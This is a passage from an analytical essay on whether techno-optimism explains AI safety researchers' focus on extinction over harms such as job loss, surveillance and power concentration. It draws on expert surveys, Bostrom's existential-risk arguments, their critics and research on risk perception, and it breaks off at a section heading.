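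- weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%)
- power centralization (23.5%)
- disinformation and influence, the category that includes surveillance (22.1%)
- loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6%)
- dangerous capabilities (21.6%)

Fewer than a quarter of the experts put power centralization in their top three. That is nearly twice the 12.5% or so that each risk would have received if they had chosen at random, but no risk came close to a majority.

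AI that pursues its own goals is missing from these five. Two features of the question probably lowered its ranking. Some people who fear takeover would have chosen dangerous capabilities, since that category covers deception and AI that spreads copies of itself. The question also covered only five years, so someone who expects AGI in 2033, like the median attendee at the summit, could consider AI takeover the greatest danger of the century and still leave it off a list that ends in 2030.

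The experts also estimated the chance that each risk would have catastrophic results within five years, first if governments and organisations took no new measures and then if they took practical, cost-effective ones. With those measures, the estimates stayed above 10% for five risks. They were 12% for dangerous capabilities, for weapons and cyberattacks, and for environmental harm, and 11% for inequality and unemployment and for power centralization.

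The panel judged power centralization and AI that pursues its own goals about equally likely to cause a catastrophe. It put the chance for AI that pursues its own goals at about 17% without new measures and 9% with them, and the chance for power centralization at 18% and 11%. The 95% interval for power centralization without new measures runs from 12% to 25%, so gaps of one or two points are far too small to rank the two risks.

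These percentages are high partly because the threshold for a catastrophe was low compared with extinction. It could be met by more than a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion, or a lasting worldwide authoritarian regime. An expert who expected automation to cause a severe recession could therefore give unemployment a high percentage without expecting most people to be permanently out of work. Likewise, the study defined power centralization as a concentration of power and resources that makes society more unequal. That is much closer to the everyday form, in which a few companies dominate, than to the authoritarian state in the summit survey.

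The experts estimated these chances only for risks in their own areas. Of them, 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm and 66 in inequality and unemployment, compared with 125 in AI with its own goals. People who study a danger may also be unusually worried about it. The top-three question is a fairer test of priorities because everyone on the panel answered it about every risk.

### What AI researchers in general worry about

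Premise 2 says that safety researchers' attention is *skewed*, which raises the question of how other people who understand the technology see the same dangers. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed 4,260 authors of AI papers in the summer of 2024. More than three-quarters worked at universities or research organisations. One question was open: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers into about fifty categories, including these:

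| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Power concentration | 3.9% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

The number of researchers who named jobs as a worry was twice the number who named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues call the result a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative, long-term dangers.

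The open question helps avoid suggesting answers to people, but the size of each group depends on how the team sorted the responses. Adding alignment and control, disempowerment (1.0%) and advanced AI (2.0%) to existential risk gives about 10%. Adding inequality, the profit motive (3.2%) and technology companies (2.1%) to power concentration gives about 13%. Both totals may count some people twice, since an answer could belong to up to three categories. With these groupings, worries related to AI takeover look about as common as those related to concentrated power.

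A person's main worry depends on how likely a danger seems as well as how bad it would be. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance might name fraud as their main worry because fraud is certain. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to human extinction or something similarly bad. Between a third and a half gave 10% or more.

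That survey also covered eleven harmful scenarios over the next thirty years. According to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, 86% of respondents thought misinformation, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Fewer said the same of manipulation of public opinion (79%), authoritarian misuse (73%) and inequality (71%). Respondents judged each scenario separately, so these figures measure how widespread each worry is, not which one researchers would put first.

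O'Donovan and colleagues object to AI Impacts' approach. They point out that the organisation focuses on existential risk, and they think asking for the probability of extinction treats researchers as forecasters and hides how uncertain they are. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, defends the method in the organisation's *FAQ*. The survey used four versions of the question, and everyone who completed it answered at least two. The median answers were 5% for three versions and 10% for the other.

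The versions agree, so it is unlikely that one odd phrase produced the result. But this doesn't fully answer the objection, because every version asked for a number, and people may give a number for something they rarely think about. O'Donovan and colleagues also have a position to defend, since they favour the view that AI is a "normal" technology. The two surveys are compatible, as many AI researchers think there is a small but serious chance of extinction, but few name it as their greatest worry.

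Summit attendees gave a median estimate of 25%, about five times the figure for AI researchers, although attendees were asked about the risk from all causes up to 2100. Much of the gap is probably a selection effect, since people who put the risk at 1% are unlikely to be invited.

These surveys of AI researchers are already old, given how much more capable AI has become since 2024. AI Impacts surveyed another group of researchers that year and titled its summary *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

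### Hope and fear in the same people

Most AI researchers are enthusiastic about AI, so they are a good test of whether enthusiasm leads to a focus on extinction. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 government survey. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI couldn't improve people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Despite this difference in optimism, both groups had the same top three when they picked from a list of possible harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

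Only 3.4% of these researchers put extinction first, far fewer than we would expect if optimism about AI were enough to make people do so. Believing that AGI was inevitable made more difference. About 5% of those who held that belief named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't.

The survey also gives critics some support, because respondents who believed in AGI were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. However, those who wanted fast development and those who were frightened may have been different people who both expected AGI. The team also compared people by their optimism, but the paper doesn't report whether optimists worried more about extinction than others did, which could have helped settle this.

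Other surveys show that many researchers are both hopeful and afraid. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a survey by Luye Bao and others in which 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. Dario Amodei's mix of hope and fear is therefore fairly common among people who work on AI. This weakens premise 1, which requires safety researchers to be *unusually* optimistic.

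The Pew Research Center found a similar pattern when it compared 1,013 AI experts with the American public. The experts were more optimistic about AI, but both groups wanted more regulation. Pew asked how people felt about AI's effects on various parts of society and who should be responsible for it, so the comparison doesn't show which failure mode people fear most.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) directly compared safety researchers with other AI researchers. Field surveyed 111 experts, about two-thirds of them academics and 9% safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the study. Their average scores are all exact multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered the main questions, so the comparison is mostly illustrative.

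On a scale from 1 to 5, the safety researchers gave the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated an average rating of 1.57, compared with 3.27 from academics and 3.57 from people in industry. The statement didn't specify a catastrophe, so someone who feared a permanent dictatorship could have given the same answer as someone who feared extinction. In an optional written answer, one expert complained that people picture rogue AI when they should think of slow harms that add up, such as fake news, inequality from automation, and autonomous weapons that make conflict more likely.

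Field also asked when humanity should build AGI. The safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon" over "never", as conditional techno-optimists would. They differed from academics most clearly in their beliefs about AI itself. They were more likely to think existing methods could produce AGI (3.57 versus 2.40 for academics), and they strongly rejected the idea that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly (1.29 versus 2.93).

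## How the idea of existential risk links extinction to a lost technological future

Techno-optimism could affect which dangers safety researchers put first through the idea of existential risk, which many of them use to rank those dangers. Nick Bostrom defined existential risk partly in terms of an advanced technological future, so people who adopt his definition may also adopt some optimism about technology. If premise 3 is true, this is the most direct way for techno-optimism to cause the skew. But the definition explains less of the skew than critics suppose, because the argument for putting extinction before present suffering depends more on ethics than on technology, and because the definition also covers permanent tyranny.

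### Catastrophes that everyone survives

Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002) to mean the danger of an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The word "potential" extends the definition to disasters that people survive. In one type, which Bostrom called a "crunch", humans live on but can never become posthuman, with abilities far beyond those of people today.

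He later rebuilt the scheme around "technological maturity". A civilisation reaches this stage when its productivity and its "control over nature" are about as great as they could ever feasibly be. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, distinguishes four kinds of existential catastrophe:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets there.
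- Flawed realization: humanity gets there in a way that wastes most of the possible value and that nobody can put right. For example, machines without consciousness might replace people.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity gets there and starts well, but later loses its prospects for good, perhaps in a war with aliens.

Permanent stagnation needn't involve violence or suffering. Technology could level off a little above where it is now, and for the next million centuries everyone could have enough to eat, live to ninety and die in bed. By Bostrom's definition, this would be an existential catastrophe comparable in seriousness to extinction, because mature technology could have supported "astronomical numbers of extremely long and fulfilling lives". He adds that it might be an existential catastrophe if people could never transform human biology. But the end of *Homo sapiens* might not be a catastrophe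 if our descendants had changed themselves into something better.

Critics are therefore right that the definition contains a technological ideal, and it owes a lot to Bostrom's transhumanism. But in practice he gave stagnation little weight. In 2002 he judged crunches much less likely than sudden extinction and thought they shouldn't dominate anyone's thinking.

### The argument of *Astronomical Waste*

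The best-known calculation behind this view comes from Bostrom's short paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which begins as an argument for settling space quickly. Bostrom estimates how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own. He assumes that it contains about 10¹³ stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros), that advanced technology could use each star to power 10⁴² computer operations per second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second. The stars could therefore run 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at once. If each mind lives for a century, a century's delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ fewer per second. Bostrom also gives a version without simulated minds, in which each star supports ten billion people and each second of delay means more than ten trillion fewer lives.

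Bostrom argues that standard utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing in the world as possible, should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four", ahead of developing technology as fast as possible. His reason is that galaxies last for billions of years. Suppose a space-faring civilisation would last a billion years and produce the same value in each of them. Starting 10 million years late would lose 1% of that value, while never starting would lose all of it. Raising the chance of success by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of at least 10 million years.

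In 2013 Bostrom used a similar calculation to argue that reducing existential risk should take priority over improving present welfare. He estimated that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10¹⁶ people could still live here. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or one chance in 100 million, would then save 100 million lives in expectation (the number of lives multiplied by the change in probability). That is a hundred times as good as saving a million people for certain. Bostrom therefore warns against spending scarce altruism on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". His proposed rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

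### Which premises are ethical and which are technological

The argument combines several premises, and rejecting each has a different effect:

| Premise | Kind | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Minds can run on computers | Technological | The supercluster supports 10²³ people at a time instead of 10³⁸ |
| People can settle other stars | Technological | Earth supports about 10⁹ people at a time, or 10¹⁶ over a billion years |
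| Humanity will be much safer once it gets through the present dangers | Empirical, partly technological | Avoiding extinction now only postpones it |
| Creating future lives matters as much as saving present ones | Ethical | Extinction is bad mainly because of what it does to people now alive |
| Value keeps adding up as lives multiply | Ethical | A vast civilisation may be little better than a large one |
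| A tiny chance of a huge gain is worth its full expected value | Ethical | Tiny cuts in risk no longer outweigh certain benefits |

Someone who thinks simulated minds and interstellar travel are fantasies can still accept Bostrom's conclusion about present welfare. His figure of 10¹⁶ lives on Earth requires neither, and it is large enough to support the conclusion without his larger cosmic estimates.

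Technology matters more to the premise about later safety. If humanity faced a 20% chance of extinction in every century, people who got through this one could expect to survive only about four more centuries, not ten million. Ben Millwood raised this kind of objection in the EA Forum discussion of Michelle Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026). He pointed out that people who expect lasting safety usually appeal to space settlement. Bostrom does too, because a disaster on one planet couldn't kill everyone if humanity had self-sustaining colonies elsewhere. So a longtermist may need optimism about technology after all, as a reason to think humanity would last.

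The ethical premises are also open to doubt. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi describe a utopia of a hundred billion free and happy people. They think it is common sense that nobody should give this up for a gamble with a 99.9% risk of extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. That suggests a limit to how good a future can be, although they think this view has serious problems of its own.

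The argument no longer puts safety first for someone who is enthusiastic about technology but cares mainly about people now alive. Bostrom calculates that extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them, a loss he considers broadly comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease. But if there is even a 1% chance that some of them will live long enough to enjoy a technological paradise, they could gain enormously from reaching it before they die, so they have to balance safety against speed. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, chooses speed, largely because of the medical progress and prosperity that AI could bring to billions of people alive today. One would expect this choice from someone who has high hopes for the technology and doesn't rest the case on the distant future.

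### The "techno-utopian approach"

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that the central concept of existential risk studies contains a contested ideal. In the 2024 version, they describe a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, strong longtermism (the view that effects on the far future can outweigh everything else) and total utilitarianism, which aims to maximise total wellbeing. They accept that an unusual view may be correct, but they object to a small and powerful group using its own values to decide what counts as a risk to everyone.

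Cremer and Kemp have some evidence that these values are unusual. Fewer than a quarter of philosophers in one survey identified with consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes utilitarianism. When the World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2007, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. Cremer and Kemp also point out that Bostrom's definition counts both extinction in a nuclear war and a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress as existential catastrophes. They doubt that many people would see the two as morally equivalent.

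Toby Ord's definition in *The Precipice* looks more neutral, since it refers only to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord wants humanity to make itself safe first and decide afterwards what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to our potential without some idea of what it is. Ord counts a permanent return to life without farming as a catastrophe, but someone who cares most about equality or virtue might not. Cremer and Kemp prefer Bostrom's definition in one respect, because he at least makes his values explicit.

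Cremer and Kemp think the ideal also influences policy. Ord ranks AI as the largest existential risk of the next hundred years, yet he recommends research on aligning it rather than delaying or stopping it. Bostrom has argued for ubiquitous surveillance as a defence against existential threats, and Cremer and Kemp worry that an authoritarian state could take over such a system. This is a more serious charge than neglect, because it means fear of extinction could lead someone to ask for more surveillance.

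Their point about delay is hard to reconcile with *Astronomical Waste*. Anyone who would accept a delay of 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point should be willing to pause AI for a decade if the pause reduced that risk even slightly. A permanent ban is harder to defend on Bostrom's terms, because it could count as stagnation.

Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, is more suspicious of the motives behind the idea, arguing that transhumanists began to emphasise safety to make their project respectable, admitting the dangers of new technologies while still calling for their creation. Gleiberman's evidence includes a 2002 strategy document in which James Hughes advised transhumanists to stress safety and fairness. But Bostrom published his first paper on existential risk that same year, so the idea probably did not come from Hughes's advice. Transhumanists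 may also have sincerely believed in the dangers, even if saying so improved their reputation.

### Fearing extinction without the ideal

People can fear extinction without having a particular vision of the future, because it would kill more than eight billion people. Counting only those deaths, cutting the risk by one percentage point would save over 80 million lives in expectation. Cremer and Kemp agree that many theories of value give reasons to worry about extinction. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future births. Bostrom offers further reasons that don't depend on utilitarianism, such as that people may have a duty to pass on what they inherited from their ancestors, and that most of the world's population would plausibly support preventing extinction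 if they thought it over.

The more likely a person thinks the catastrophe is, the less they need the technological ideal to justify working on it. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million probably needs a very large future to justify spending a career on it. But the median estimate at the February 2026 summit was 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment. A person who gave extinction alone half that chance, and thought more work would reduce the risk, could make it their top priority even if they expected humanity to stay on Earth forever with today's technology. A critic would have to dispute the probability or the value of the work to change that person's mind.

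Bostrom's argument justifies more than this ordinary fear does. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought that the death of the last 1% would make much more difference than the death of the other 99%, because it would end a history that might otherwise last a billion years. Someone who counts only the people killed would disagree, and would consider an engineered pandemic that leaves some survivors nearly as bad as extinction.

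### Permanent tyranny

Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers both extinction and permanent dictatorship, without ranking extinction higher. His 2002 paper, which introduced the concept, includes a repressive world government among the "shrieks", which are posthuman worlds that achieve only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable. He suggests that a small group could create such a government by controlling the first superintelligence and choosing its goals, which would be an AI-enabled human takeover. The Alignment Forum's entry on *Existential risk* also gives both extinction and permanent global totalitarianism as examples.

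The definition excludes harms that end. Bostrom classed both major worldwide recessions and a Nazi-style empire that lasted only a decade as "endurable", though he called such an empire extremely horrible. He described the world wars and AIDS as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Someone who thinks this way will rank lost wages and police surveillance low unless they could lead to something permanent. That supports the critics on work and surveillance, but a longtermist who expected no space travel could rank these harms just as low.

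Critics can also object to Bostrom's reason for including tyranny, which is that it would achieve so little of the good that a posthuman world could contain. This reason puts little emphasis on the tyranny's victims. On his definition, a gentle world government that permanently blocked further technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, while a murderous one that fell after ten years would not, provided humanity recovered.

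People often use "existential risk" more narrowly than Bostrom defined it. Émile Torres observed in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (2015) that most writers seemed to mean human extinction, and MacAskill has remarked that people easily confuse existential risk with extinction risk. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists eleven entries under sudden extinction and only four under shrieks. Some of the skew toward extinction may therefore come from people mistaking the broad category for its most obvious member, which they could do without being techno-optimists.

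Preventing extinction can also conflict with preventing tyranny. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a 1% risk that terrorists will kill everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its lasting authoritarian control would make all future civilisation 5% worse. The expected value of the future is 99% of its full value without the government and 95% with it. Under maxipok, the government is still the better choice, because a 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb, so one counterexample doesn't refute him. But anyone who applied the rule strictly could accept far too much concentrated power.

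### Who guides the future

Hutchinson argues that extinction is still a special case because it is clearly permanent, whereas most attempts to influence the distant future fade away and dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died. MacAskill and Assadi think AGI could make a regime permanent too. An AI system that enforced a constitution could copy itself, keep backups and check that its goals hadn't changed. A dictator might need to stay in power for only a few decades before such a system became available.

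In a comment on Hutchinson's post, MacAskill argued that AI safety is "about who we want to guide the future" rather than whether there will be one. He thought that in most cases where AI disempowers humanity, the human species survives, and that in essentially all of them AI settles other stars. He also thought that even if a pandemic killed everyone, another intelligent species would probably evolve on Earth. He therefore gave a less than 1% chance that an event before 2100 would stop Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. He gave a more than 50% chance to an event that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation.

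If MacAskill is right, a strict concern for the cosmic future makes human extinction less important, while the critics' explanation would lead us to expect the opposite. MacAskill and Assadi point out that someone who wanted only to keep human-originating civilisation going would have no reason to work on AI alignment, since an AI that killed everyone could carry that civilisation on.

Several people in the discussion objected to his estimates. Tristan Katz thought there were compelling arguments that disempowerment would most likely end in extinction. A commenter called Jari asked whether the 1% figure accounted for mirror life (artificial organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and destructive technologies not yet invented. MacAskill responded to the doubts about takeover by putting humanity's chance of surviving past 2100 at perhaps 80%. He argued that sustaining today's civilisation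 would take about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so a few AI systems with a slight wish to keep humans around would be enough. They might do so out of nostalgia, for example, or to keep a promise.

That argument may well show that keeping humanity alive would take few resources, but it is less reassuring about a violent struggle for control. Humanity could survive a takeover that killed billions of people, and someone without a cosmic vision mainly fears those deaths.

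Another commenter, Lucas Tucker, asked whether MacAskill's view would make AI safety more about empowering the right people than about aligning any particular technology. It needn't, because AI systems with bad goals would also be bad guides. Hutchinson suggests that an AI's goals may be alien to ours, while human rulers usually have some use for other humans. Someone could agree with MacAskill about what is at stake and still fear AI takeover more than human tyranny, because they expect AI to treat people worse.

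## Other ways enthusiasm for technology could steer attention, and rival explanations

Enthusiasm for technology could also affect priorities in ways unrelated to the size of the future. It could distort people's judgement of risks, lead them to leave social problems for a future AI to solve, or draw them to problems that suit engineers. For critics, the most promising of these explanations is the hope that AI will solve social problems. The psychological research supports their case less, because it suggests that people who love a technology play down all its dangers, including extinction. Researchers' training, employers, donors, wealth and forecasts could produce some of the skew even if enthusiasm had no effect.

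### The affect heuristic

People often seem to judge a technology by how they feel about it. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, call this shortcut the affect heuristic ("affect" is psychologists' word for a feeling that something is good or bad). Someone with warm feelings about nuclear power will rate its benefits high and its risks low without working out either. People usually think that the riskier something is, the less beneficial it is, though in reality risks and benefits probably tend to rise together, because people ban things that are both dangerous and useless.

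Finucane and her colleagues tested the idea in two experiments. They first asked 54 Australian psychology students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as bicycles and pesticides. Some students had unlimited time, while others had about five seconds per item, which left little time for reasoning. The average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.33 without time pressure and −0.45 with it, where −1 would mean perfect opposites. The difference was borderline statistically significant.

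In the other experiment, 213 American students read short texts about either the risks or the benefits of a technology. After they read that nuclear power had a good safety record, students' average rating of its risks fell from 7.48 to 6.61 out of 10. Their average rating of its benefits also rose, from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text was only about safety.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 American and British adults and found much the same pattern, except that reading about a technology's low benefits didn't make it seem riskier. They point out that neither experiment proves that feelings are the cause. People might form one overall judgement of whether a technology is worth having and use it to answer both questions.

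Perceived risk and perceived benefit are also negatively correlated in opinions about AI, though more weakly among experts. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public to rate scenarios about AI's future. The correlation was −0.64 for the public and −0.30 for the experts.

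If the affect heuristic shaped safety researchers' priorities, the enthusiasts among them would play down every danger, including extinction. Marc Andreessen fits this prediction, but Dario Amodei and Eliezer Yudkowsky don't, because they think AI could bring both enormous benefits and enormous harm. The weak correlation among experts allows for many such exceptions to the heuristic.

Critics could save the explanation by supposing that researchers feel differently about different kinds of AI. Researchers might admire chatbots and face recognition as clever engineering, and so overlook lost jobs and surveillance, while dreading an uncontrollable superintelligence. That would produce the skew critics describe. But if critics can choose which feelings go with which kind of AI, the theory can fit almost any set of priorities.

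### Cultural cognition

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, studies cultural cognition, people's tendency to accept or dismiss claims about danger according to the kind of society they prefer. *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2005) places people on two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to solidarist. Individualists have a motive to doubt that pollution is dangerous, because the danger would justify restraining markets, while egalitarians have a motive to believe it, because they already resent industry for creating inequality.

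People can worry little about one danger and a lot about another. In survey results that Kahan published on the Cultural Cognition Project's website in 2013, white American men who were both hierarchical and individualist worried much less than everyone else about climate change and guns. But they worried more about government regulation, restrictions on handguns, and privately owned drones.

The early Extropians were individualists who distrusted government. Kahan's theory suggests that people like them would worry a lot about state surveillance and dictatorship, and less about monopolies and inequality. It also suggests they would be suspicious of warnings about extinction, because the obvious response is government control of AI. Max More and Andreessen roughly fit this description, but Yudkowsky, who wants a treaty backed by force, doesn't. If safety researchers neglect state surveillance,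 a distrust of authority inherited from the Extropians is unlikely to be the reason, because it should make them worry about surveillance more.

Cultural values seem to matter for opinions about AI. In *What Governs Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 technology workers who were taking an online master's degree in computer science. Individualism, egalitarianism, risk aversion and scepticism about technology all helped explain people's attitudes. The alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey leaned progressive, so we should expect the field to contain egalitarian worries as well as libertarian ones.

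Another version of the theory doesn't depend on people's politics. *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2007) argues that people accept or dismiss claims about risk partly to protect their place in groups that matter to them. For many recruits to AI safety, that group is the AI safety community itself. Someone whose friends and career are in that community has a motive to accept evidence about AI takeover, whether or not they like technology. AI ethics researchers have a similar motive to doubt it. Kahan doesn't think this tendency is necessarily a bias, because trusting people who share one's values is usually a good way to learn what scientists have found.

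Kahan's research also offers a different explanation for the field's history. In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) gave about 350 Americans a balanced account of nanotechnology's benefits and risks, and gave about 1,500 others only a short definition. The balanced account divided people according to their values. People who already knew about nanotechnology tended to like it, probably because a general liking for technology had led them both to read about it and to approve of it, rather than because learning about it had changed their views.

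This is a selection effect, and it may have happened with AI too. In the 1990s, few people except technology enthusiasts read about superintelligence. The first people to notice its dangers were therefore likely to be enthusiasts, even if their enthusiasm did not affect how they ranked those dangers. Premise 1 could then have been true of the founders whether or not premise 3 is true.

### Leaving the other problems to AI

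A researcher might also neglect unemployment and dictatorship because they expect AI to solve these problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, set out this reasoning as an objection to their own view. According to the objection, a misaligned superintelligence will take over, so the other problems won't matter, while people can use an aligned one to solve them. Alignment is therefore the only problem that needs work now.

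This argument relies partly on techno-optimism. Only someone who thinks a controllable superintelligence could repair an unjust economy or weaken a dictator has a reason to postpone those problems. A complete pessimist about technology could accept the argument's claims about misaligned AI, but would have no reason to expect an aligned system to help with those problems later. The resulting priorities are close to those critics complain about, with alignment first and nearly everything else later.

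Nobody seems to have measured how many safety researchers reason this way. Loi and colleagues quote MacAskill and Moorhouse calling the idea a "tempting plan", although they raise it mainly to explain its limits. Loi and colleagues also report that when an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about AI's energy use, he replied that the technology's benefits for the climate alone would far outweigh the energy it uses. These examples show that people discuss the idea, but not that it determines anyone's research.

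MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the argument holds for some problems. A chemist who spends this year searching for new drugs by hand will have achieved little if AI can do the same search far faster next year. But they think the argument fails when a problem arrives before AI can help, or when people can only solve it in advance.

AI-enabled human takeover meets both conditions. A would-be dictator could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country, and would then control the superintelligence that everyone else had hoped to ask for help. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger probably comes earlier than AI takeover, because AI systems could seize power more easily with willing human partners who already had some power.

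Some safeguards are available only while nobody knows who will win the race to build superintelligence. The United States and China could agree now that whichever country builds it first will share the benefits. Each might well prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of getting them all, but the winner would no longer have that reason to share once the race was over. Nearly all Americans might now support rules against a small group taking over the government, but people who expected to gain power from AI would later resist them. Political terms last for years and replacing a chief executive takes time, so voters and boards may already be choosing the people who will be in charge when superintelligence is built.

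These limits apply less to work and surveillance. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss surveillance mainly as a way a regime could stay in power, and add that it could also catch bioterrorists and people plotting a coup. They discuss falling wages as a source of concentrated wealth. If workers receive a much smaller share of income, most of the gains from growth will go to the owners of capital and land, and others will find it harder to regain influence through hard work. A reader who accepted this might still put off dealing with unemployment itself, hoping that aligned AI would make everyone rich.

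But workers may also have limited time to act. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that machine-learning researchers organise soon and refuse to work for irresponsible companies, because they will lose most of their influence once AI can do their research. The same reasoning applies to translators and lorry drivers, who can strike for a share of the gains only while employers need them.

### Problems that engineers can solve

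People who love technology may focus on dangers that technology can remove. Loi and colleagues suspect that longtermists pay more attention to risks that are easy to model, such as misaligned AI, than to those with long chains of causes. In one such chain, human rights violations weaken democracy, governments become unable to cooperate, and nobody can respond to an existential threat. They consider this path to the collapse of civilisation about as plausible as misaligned AI, but acknowledge that only further research could show how common the bias towards easily modelled risks is.

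Research on climate change gives the idea some indirect support. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) found in *The Second National Risk and Culture Study* that presenting the issue differently can make audiences with particular values more willing to consider evidence that climate change is a serious risk. Engineers might likewise take a danger more seriously when the proposed remedy is engineering.

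A preference for engineering would affect which work people do on each danger, but not necessarily which danger they put first. Engineers worried about extinction would work on alignment rather than treaties, and those worried about surveillance would write privacy software rather than address police powers. AI ethics papers show something like this, with far more on privacy than on surveillance and policing. Human takeover has a technical side too. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to decide in advance what an AI should do if a president gives it an order that may conflict with the constitution. Unemployment is harder to turn into an engineering problem, so this explanation fits its absence best.

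Few respondents at the February 2026 summit thought technical research needed extra resources most, so researchers may do it mostly because they are good at it.

### Training, employers and donors

Technical training could therefore produce the same pattern among people with no special love of technology. It may explain why worried researchers study neural networks instead of treaties, but it doesn't seem to make people afraid of extinction. The experts in Brauner and colleagues' survey saw less risk in AI than the public did, and they thought it less likely that AI would destroy humanity or escape human control within ten years. They were more likely than the public to expect AI to favour certain groups of people, a typical concern of AI ethics. The sample wasn't representative, since most of the experts were from Germany and the team found many of them through its own contacts. But O'Shaughnessy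 and colleagues similarly found that experts were more supportive than the public of using AI, but not more supportive of regulating it.

Working for AI companies explains safety researchers' neglect of corporate power and job losses better than techno-optimism does. Loi and colleagues argue that fear of superintelligence suits these companies, whose profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it kills everyone. A tax on automation would cost them money much sooner.

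This argument doesn't account for the fact that people who believe AI may kill everyone often ask for a halt to its development, which would cost an AI company more than most privacy laws. Employers therefore have a reason to encourage research that makes models easier to control, but not research on how to stop building them. Their influence also can't explain the priorities of Yudkowsky's research institute, which doesn't sell AI and campaigns against the companies that do.

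Donors who fear catastrophe can also influence researchers outside companies through the work they fund. Loi and his colleagues think this influence extends to politics. In 2022 a fellowship run by Coefficient Giving, under its old name, placed someone with US Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that the donor had access to an important office, but not that the donor changed Heinrich's priorities.

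Donor demand also doesn't explain why donors prefer to fund work on catastrophes. If the reason is techno-optimism, premise 3 would be true of the field's donors even if it were false of most people in the field.

### Wealth and demographics

Money can protect people from many of the dangers that worry AI ethics researchers, but not from extinction. A well-paid programmer with savings can survive a year without work, and may live in a neighbourhood that the police seldom watch. Such a programmer might rank extinction first because it is one of the few dangers that threaten them personally. They would also have reason to fear a dictator who could confiscate their savings.

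However, research finds that white American men tend to report less fear of a wide range of dangers, from pollution to blood transfusions, than women and minorities do. If safety researchers, a large majority of whom are men, followed that pattern, the field would be less worried about both extinction and surveillance. Feeling politically powerless explains some of the difference between groups, but not all of it.

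In their survey of 1,800 Americans, Kahan and colleagues found that sex and race had an effect only in combination with particular values, such as a belief in hierarchy. We can therefore infer little about AI safety's priorities from the share of men in the field unless we also know what those men value.

### Short timelines

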